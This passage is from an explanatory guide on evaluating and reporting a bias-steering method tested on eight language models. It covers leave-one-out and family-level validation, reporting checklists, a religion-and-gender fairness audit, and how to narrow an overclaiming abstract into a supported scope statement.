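Another remedy is to omit one success and one failure together and check only whether the rule ranks that pair correctly. Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues (2018), in *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, found this method almost unbiased in samples of 30. The running example has 12 such pairs, and omitting any one of them would leave five successes and one failure to work from.

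Neither remedy would fix the team's rule. The cutoff depends on the scores nearest to it, not on an average, so distributional bias barely affects it. With the correction by Austin and colleagues, the rule still gets seven out of eight right and misses C, whichever extra model the team removes.

### Predicting the size of the change

The team could also fit a straight line that predicts each model's change from its starting score. With all eight models, the line has an R-squared of 0.86. With leave-one-out, this falls to 0.78 if the baseline is the average of all eight models, or 0.83 if it is the average of the other seven.

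Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, derived a formula for how strong a relationship must be before leave-one-out can be expected to give an R-squared above zero. With n cases, p features and evenly spread values, the features must explain at least this share of the variance in the wider population:

1/n + (1 − 1/n) × (p + 1)/n

For eight models, this threshold is 0.34 with one feature and 0.45 with two. Uneven values raise it, and with the running example's starting scores it is about 0.38. Tipton checked the formula on samples of 30 or more, so it is only a rough guide for eight. It implies that a feature that truly explains a quarter of the differences between models would probably look worthless in a study of this size.

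The team's leave-one-out estimate of 0.78 is poor evidence that steering works better on more biased models, even though it is well above zero, because regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. Regression to the mean affects the held-out model as much as the other seven, so predicting it raises the rule's leave-one-out score. A test on new models would have the same problem unless the team measured each starting score twice.

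### Leaving out whole families

Hiding one model doesn't make it new if a close relative stays in the data. Suppose B and C are two sizes from one family. When the team hides B, it can still learn from C's failure. If it hides the whole family, the six remaining models all improved, so it has no failure from which to set a cutoff and can only predict improvement, which is wrong for both B and C. The data would then fit "steering fails on this family" just as well as "steering fails on models with low starting scores".

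Related models tend to share errors. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) used leave-one-out on 93 open models, predicting each model's parameter count from its score on factual questions. Half of the predictions were within a factor of 1.48 of the true count, and 72 per cent were within a factor of 2. The worst misses included overestimates of Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B, by factors of about 3.5 to 4.2, and underestimates of a cluster of small Qwen models.

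Several recent studies leave out families for this reason. *ModelLens* (2026), which introduces a system for recommending models, points out that hiding models at random tests only how well a system works within a population it has already seen. Its harder test hides 13 families at once, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma. *LLMTrace* (2025) does the same kind of test on a detector of AI-written text. The researchers trained the detector on models from every company but one, then tested it on a model from the excluded company. The detector's score fell by less than 1.5 per cent for each of three companies, which is good evidence that it had not just learned patterns specific to particular families.

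*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) used 14 models from OpenAI, Meta and Google to pick a short, fixed set of test questions, then used those questions to rank three models from other families. The ranking was perfect on five of nine combinations of dataset and scoring method. On two others, both from TruthfulQA, its correlation with the correct order was −0.27 and −0.33. With three models, −0.33 means that two of the three pairs were in the wrong order. The results from the 14 original models gave no sign of this problem.

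Deciding what counts as a family takes some judgement. One of the test models in *LLMTrace* was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further. Removing DeepSeek's other models leaves this model's Qwen relatives in the analysis. Steering methods depend on a model's internals, so the relevant family is probably that of the original weights. A team can run the analysis under both groupings and publish both results.

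### What to report

A percentage such as "88 per cent leave-one-out accuracy" leaves out nearly everything a reader needs. With so few models, the team can print the whole table of predictions and results. Readers can then see that the wrong prediction was for a model next to the cutoff, and that only the result for B distinguishes the rule from a guess.

Beside the table, the team should report the score of a trivial rule and an exact interval, noting that overlapping training sets make the interval too narrow. For yes-or-no results, the trivial rule always predicts the most common outcome among all the models, fixed in advance so that leaving one out can't change it. For quantities, it predicts the average of the other models. The team must also state whether it repeated the choice of feature in every round and whether it left out single models or families. In the running example, it could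 write: "With the cutoff set on the other seven models, we predicted seven of eight results correctly. Always predicting improvement gets six right. We chose the starting score as the feature after seeing all eight results."

Varoquaux still considers cross-validation the best available way to test whether a rule predicts new cases, but he doesn't expect refining it to solve the problem of small samples. He recommends larger samples or preregistered analyses. For the team, that means testing a rule fixed in advance on new models. A guesser who is right 75 per cent of the time has a 5.6 per cent chance of making ten correct predictions in a row and a 4.2 per cent chance of making eleven, so the rule needs eleven straight successes before its record would be unlikely for such a guesser at the 5 per cent level. If it misses once, it needs 17 correct out of 18. Fewer predictions are enough if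 some of the new models start below the cutoff.

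## Writing the scope statement and checking someone else's

A scope statement lists the models, tests, groups and uses that a result covers. The team now knows enough to write one, and it can borrow from several published checklists and templates.

### What the existing checklists ask for

Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, propose a Fairness Card, a short form to accompany a new model or a paper that claims to have made a model fairer. Bean and colleagues end their review of 445 benchmarks with a checklist for people who build them. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) lists 32 items for scientific studies that use machine learning. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS requires a completed checklist with every paper. In psychology, Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017), in *Constraints on Generality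 (COG)*, ask authors to state the people, materials and situations to which they expect their findings to apply.

| Instrument | What it asks about scope | Does it ask for the number and kind of models tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness Card | Model version, groups, prompts, harms and uses that the audit doesn't cover | Only the version of the one model it describes |
| Benchmark checklist | Which parts of the construct the test covers and leaves out | No |
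| REFORMS | The population behind the claim, why the sample represents it, and where the findings should not hold | A description of every model trained, but as a tool of the study and not as a case |
| NeurIPS checklist | Whether the abstract and introduction match how far the results generalise | No, although it mentions tests on "a few datasets or with a few runs" |
| Constraints on generality | The target population of participants, materials and procedures, and any dependence on time | Not by name |

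None of the five covers how many language models a team tested or how it chose them. A Fairness Card describes one system, so the running example would need eight cards, and none would have a field for how the team picked its models. Kapoor and colleagues write mainly for studies in which the cases are people or events, and they place research on machine-learning methods outside their scope. They point out that an earlier checklist for such research doesn't cover the population behind a claim, because the research usually aims for a better benchmark score. *BiMi sheets for bias mitigation methods* (2024) is a separate proposal, aimed at interventions themselves.

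The questions in REFORMS and the psychology statement are useful here if one reads "language models" in place of "patients" or "participants". The team would have to name the population it is making a claim about, say where its eight models came from, and explain why they represent that population. It would struggle to defend eight freely downloadable models as a sample of commercial ones. SPSP's *Guidelines and examples for writing an effective constraints on generality section*, written for social psychologists, recommend discussing how a sample's characteristics might affect the result, so by that standard the team would need to do more than report that it tested eight models.

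Simons and colleagues also suggest that authors state the limits that have evidence behind them, those closely tied to the subject of the study, and those that experts would consider plausible even if nobody has tested them. Authors don't have to guess at other limits.

The Fairness Card is the most detailed of the five on prompts, decoding, refusals and scoring. Vladimirova and colleagues recommend a lighter version for academic papers, whose listed contents omit the field on mitigations and trade-offs. A team that reports an intervention should keep that field, because no other field on the card covers side effects.

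### An audit with two verdicts

To show why a card should describe the prompts, Vladimirova and colleagues audited a single model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They asked it to write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four jobs, using four kinds of request: a job applicant's profile, a story, a bullet-point account of an incident at work, and a memo for a human-resources department. With five wordings of each request, two decoding settings and five runs, they collected 3,200 texts.

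A program flagged every text that contained one of 12 words, including "submissive", "aggressive" and "quiet". The audit rule was to flag the model if the rate of flagged texts for any group exceeded 5 per cent.

| Request | Christian men | Muslim men | Christian women | Muslim women | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job profile | 6.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% | Flagged |
| Story | 21.0% | 23.0% | 18.5% | 13.5% | Flagged |
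| Workplace incident | 4.0% | 13.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | Flagged |
| Memo | 0.5% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 1.0% | Not flagged |

An auditor would have flagged the model for all four groups using only stories, but for none using only memos. The paper's prose gives memo figures that differ from its full table in two places, but readers can resolve the discrepancy because the paper includes that table.

The verdicts on memos and job profiles are uncertain. Each cell contains 200 texts, so the highest memo rate, 4.0 per cent, is 8 texts. Even if all 200 were independent, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 2 to 8 per cent, which includes the cutoff. The interval for the highest job-profile rate, about 4 to 11 per cent, also includes it. Chance could have reversed either verdict, but it can't explain the difference between memos and stories.

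It is less clear that the stories were more stereotyped. The program would flag a story about a quiet office regardless of who worked there, and the stories were about a quarter longer than the other texts. A set of stories about people with no stated religion or gender would have shown how often the flagged words appear anyway. Vladimirova and colleagues accept that the differences between requests reflect what each request asks for, not the model's fairness. The audit is good evidence that a fairness verdict needs to name the kind of request it is based on, but much weaker evidence about how Qwen treats Muslims or Christians.

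In a smaller test, the same researchers asked a Mistral model which of two people, Philippe or Elena, was the manager, after an irrelevant hint about their hobbies. The model chose Elena in 25 of 50 answers and Philippe in 13 with one version of the hint and a low temperature. At a higher temperature, it chose Elena in 13 and Philippe in 14. The researchers conclude that two reasonable audits could reach opposite conclusions, although 13 against 14 is closer to a tie than a reversal.

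The card for the Qwen audit has an out-of-scope field, which rules out decisions about hiring, credit and healthcare, as well as "claims that generalise to other Qwen versions or other model families". Few papers on interventions include anything this clear. The exclusion of broader claims also applies to the paper's own title, which is about generative models in general. The audit can only illustrate that broader argument, so support for it has to come from the other studies that Vladimirova and colleagues cite.

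### The abstract, overclaimed and corrected

Suppose the team gave every model 2,000 questions in ten layouts and kept the settings it had chosen on model A. Its first draft reads:

> *Steering Reduces Bias in Language Models.* Language models reproduce harmful stereotypes. We introduce a steering method that reduces bias by 58 per cent without retraining. It generalises across eight models and works on every model with a starting bias above 0.08. Leave-one-out validation confirms this rule with 88 per cent accuracy.

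Every number in this draft is correct. The fall from 0.12 to 0.05 is 58 per cent, all six models above 0.08 improved, and seven out of eight is 88 per cent. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes a similar type of error, in which researchers report a model's accuracy correctly but oversell where and when it works. A corrected version could read:

> *Steering Lowered BBQ Gender-Bias Scores on Six of Eight Language Models.* We developed a steering method on model A and applied it with the same settings to models B to H. On BBQ's ambiguous gender questions, the bias score fell from 0.12 to 0.05 on A. It also fell on D to H, but not on B or C. Across the seven models not used in development, the average change was −0.033, and the 95 per cent range for a new model is −0.13 to +0.065. On A, a plain instruction worked about as well. Steering also raised A's race-bias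 score from 0.06 to 0.10 and lowered its accuracy on questions with a stated answer from 90 to 84 per cent. B and C had the lowest starting scores, a pattern we noticed afterwards and have not tested on new models. In a leave-one-out check, a cutoff on the starting score predicted seven of eight results, compared with six for always predicting improvement.

The corrected abstract names the models and separates A, the model used for development, from the others. A real paper would replace the letters with the names of exact checkpoints, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so that anyone who uses one of them can find its result.

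The revised statement replaces "bias" with the score on BBQ's ambiguous gender questions, so readers concerned about religion or free-text answers can see that the study doesn't cover them.

The statement no longer includes the 58 per cent figure because it described only model A, which improved more than all but one of the other models. The average for the other seven gives a better idea of the typical effect, and the range beside it shows that a new model's score could rise.

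The team names B and C as the two failures because someone who plans to use model C needs to know that it failed, and couldn't learn that from "six of eight" alone. Their scores rose only within the noise, so the abstract says just that they did not fall.

The 0.08 rule is now described as a pattern the team noticed afterwards. The cutoff is gone because eight models are too few to establish it. The leave-one-out result now appears next to its baseline, and it is the first thing to cut if the conference has a strict word limit.

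The first draft leaves out the plain instruction, the race score and accuracy. The sentences about them are probably the most useful to anyone deciding whether to use the method on model A.

The discussion section has room for a fuller scope statement, along the lines that Simons and colleagues propose:

> We expect the drop on models A, D, E, F, G and H to recur with new BBQ gender questions in English. We have not tested closed models, other languages or free-text answers, and we would not assume the method works in those cases. It may not help models that already show little bias. Anyone who uses it should measure bias against other groups, because it raised the race score on model A.

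### Matching the verb to the evidence

Much of the overclaiming in the first draft comes from its verbs. Each of these wordings needs different evidence:

| Wording | Evidence it needs | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| "can reduce the score" | A drop on at least one model that exceeds both the noise and the effect of a sham intervention | Supported by model A |
| "reduced the score on six of eight models" | The results, with every tested model counted | Supported |
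| "reduces the score on average" | An interval for the average that lies below zero, from models not used in development | Not supported (−0.067 to +0.002) |
| "is expected to reduce the score" | A range for a new model that lies below zero, or a rule that has passed a test on new models | Not supported (−0.13 to +0.065) |
| "reduces bias in language models" | All of the above on a representative set of models, and evidence that the score measures bias in general | Not supported |

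"Can reduce" is accurate, but many people will take it to mean "usually reduces", so it is safer with a count beside it. The past tense also helps, since "reduced" refers to tests that somebody ran, while "reduces" sounds like a general law.

A team may want to say that the method will probably help a new model. In the running example this is a fair reading of the data, since the estimated chance of a rise is only about one in five. The team should report that figure and the assumption behind it, that the new model is similar to the ones the team tested.

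### Why a limitations paragraph is not enough

The team could keep its first draft and add a paragraph near the end of the paper: "Our evaluation covers eight models and one benchmark. Future work could extend it." This would not correct the abstract. Both sentences would still be true if the method had worked on all eight models, so a reader would not learn from them that it failed on B and C. The claim about language models would also remain, and the reader would have to work out how much of it holds.

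Simons and colleagues argue that readers who find no stated limits assume the broadest generalisation. Many people will see only a paper's title and abstract, in search results or in another paper's summary, so a limit stated only in the body can't prevent them from making that assumption.

The NeurIPS checklist has one item on whether a paper discusses its limitations and another on whether the claims in its abstract and introduction match its results. Under the second item, the abstract and introduction should also state important limitations. A paper with an excellent limitations section therefore still fails the second item if its abstract overclaims.

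Researchers often claim that a method generalises without testing it, and a longer limitations section can't replace the missing tests. *Natural language processing algorithms for mapping clinical text fragments onto ontology concepts* reviews programs that link phrases in medical records to standard medical terms. Of the studies that claimed their program was generalisable, only five (22 per cent) had checked this on outside data.

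A title can't include every qualification, but it can name the test and the number of models, as the corrected one does, or describe the method without claiming a result. "A Steering Method for Gender Bias, Tested on Eight Language Models" is short and makes no claim that the team can't support.

### A reader's check

A reader can check somebody else's claim in the following order. The early steps take a minute or two and often settle the matter.

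| Step | Sign that something has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down which models, groups and uses the title and abstract claim to cover. | The claim is about "language models" or "bias", with no qualification. |
| 2. Count the models and the families, leaving out any model used for development. | The count appears only in an appendix, or most of the models are sizes of one family. |
| 3. Find the test, the groups and the scoring rule. | The abstract promises less bias, but the methods section describes one category of one test. |
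| 4. Look for the full counts of answers and for results on other groups. | The bias score fell, but the paper doesn't give the share of "unknown" answers. |
| 5. Compare the change with the noise. | There is no interval, or the interval covers only the questions while the claim is about models. |
| 6. Look for a sham intervention and a plain instruction. | The untouched model is the only comparison. |
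| 7. Look for failures. | A model appears in one table and is missing from the next, without an explanation. |
| 8. Find out when the authors wrote down any condition of success. | The cutoff falls neatly between the successes and the failures, and no dated document contains it. |
| 9. For a leave-one-out result, find what the authors left out and how well a trivial rule would do. | The paper gives a percentage and no baseline. |
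| 10. Write your own one-sentence claim from the results table and compare it with the abstract. | Your sentence is much narrower. |

A warning sign doesn't prove that the claim is false. A noise estimate may be missing only because it wasn't published, and a reader with access to the individual answers can calculate it. The order of the steps matters because passing a later one can't fully make up for failing an earlier one. If the test covers only gender, it can't support a claim about bias in general, even with perfect controls and a very small margin of error.

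Step 10 is the most useful for a reviewer, because the reviewer can send the narrower sentence to the authors as a suggested replacement.

### Objections to reporting standards

Vladimirova and colleagues worry that a standard form will turn into box-ticking. An organisation could fill in a Fairness Card, point to it as proof of good conduct and carry on as before. They reply that the card standardises what people disclose and leaves the definition of fairness open, so that disagreements become visible. They concede that a developer could still choose prompts that make the model look good.

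Some evidence suggests that checklists change behaviour. According to Kapoor and colleagues, only about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce their results. After the conference introduced a checklist the next year, the share rose above 75 per cent, even though sharing was optional. There was no comparison group, and code sharing may have been spreading anyway. Checking whether a paper comes with code is also much easier than checking whether its abstract overclaims. Checklists have not solved the problem. *ReproEvalCard* (2026) reports that, in an audit of 55 papers published between 2022 and 2025 on systems built from language models, 75 per cent lacked controls for randomness.

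Checklist questions that ask for specifics are harder to answer carelessly. An author can answer "yes" to "Do your claims match your results?" without much thought, but a request to list every model and its result requires a written answer. Bean and colleagues recommend publishing the completed checklist with an explanation for each skipped item. NeurIPS tells reviewers that a justified "no" is generally not a reason to reject a paper. This gives authors less reason to answer dishonestly, but it also means the checklist has little force unless reviewers read the answers.

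Narrow claims are more useful than broad ones to people who deploy models, despite the complaint that they are of little use. A company that runs a ninth model can't tell whether steering will work on it from either "the score fell on six of eight models" or "steering reduces bias in language models". But the broad claim seems to settle the question, so a company that relied on it might skip the test that would reveal a rise in race bias. From the narrow claim, the company can learn roughly what range to expect and which side effects to measure. A company that runs model G also has a direct result to start from.

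Narrow claims are also easier to build on. *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018) argues that it is often impossible to decide after the fact whether a new study repeated an old one, and that stating the limits in advance removes the ambiguity. If a later team finds no effect on a closed model, the scope statement above makes clear that this extends the original result and doesn't contradict it. Deployers still need general conclusions eventually, but those have to come from combining many studies that report their models and scores in comparable ways. That is very hard when researchers write each abstract as if the result applied everywhere.

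Authors still have a practical reason to resist writing a scope statement, since a bold abstract may attract more attention than a careful one. Simons and colleagues therefore want journals to require the statement from everyone, so that careful authors aren't at a disadvantage.

Reporting standards don't require testing many models, so small laboratories that can't afford to do so can still meet them. A team with one model can meet every item above by publishing "steering lowered the score on model A", with good controls and a full table of side effects. This is more useful than shallow tests of eight models that can't distinguish a real drop from noise. Some improvements take little extra work, such as dividing the same number of questions among ten layouts, or releasing the code so that a group with more computers can run the other models.

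Authors may reasonably worry that reviewers will reject such a paper. The main NeurIPS reviewing guidelines (NeurIPS, 2026) include a category for promising ideas too large to validate in a single paper, and another for negative results. The first requires high originality, so it won't suit a routine variation on an existing method. Under the guidelines for the evaluations and datasets track (NeurIPS, 2026), reviewers should reward authors who are open about limitations. If reviewers still ask for more models, a small team can offer to add one from a different developer.
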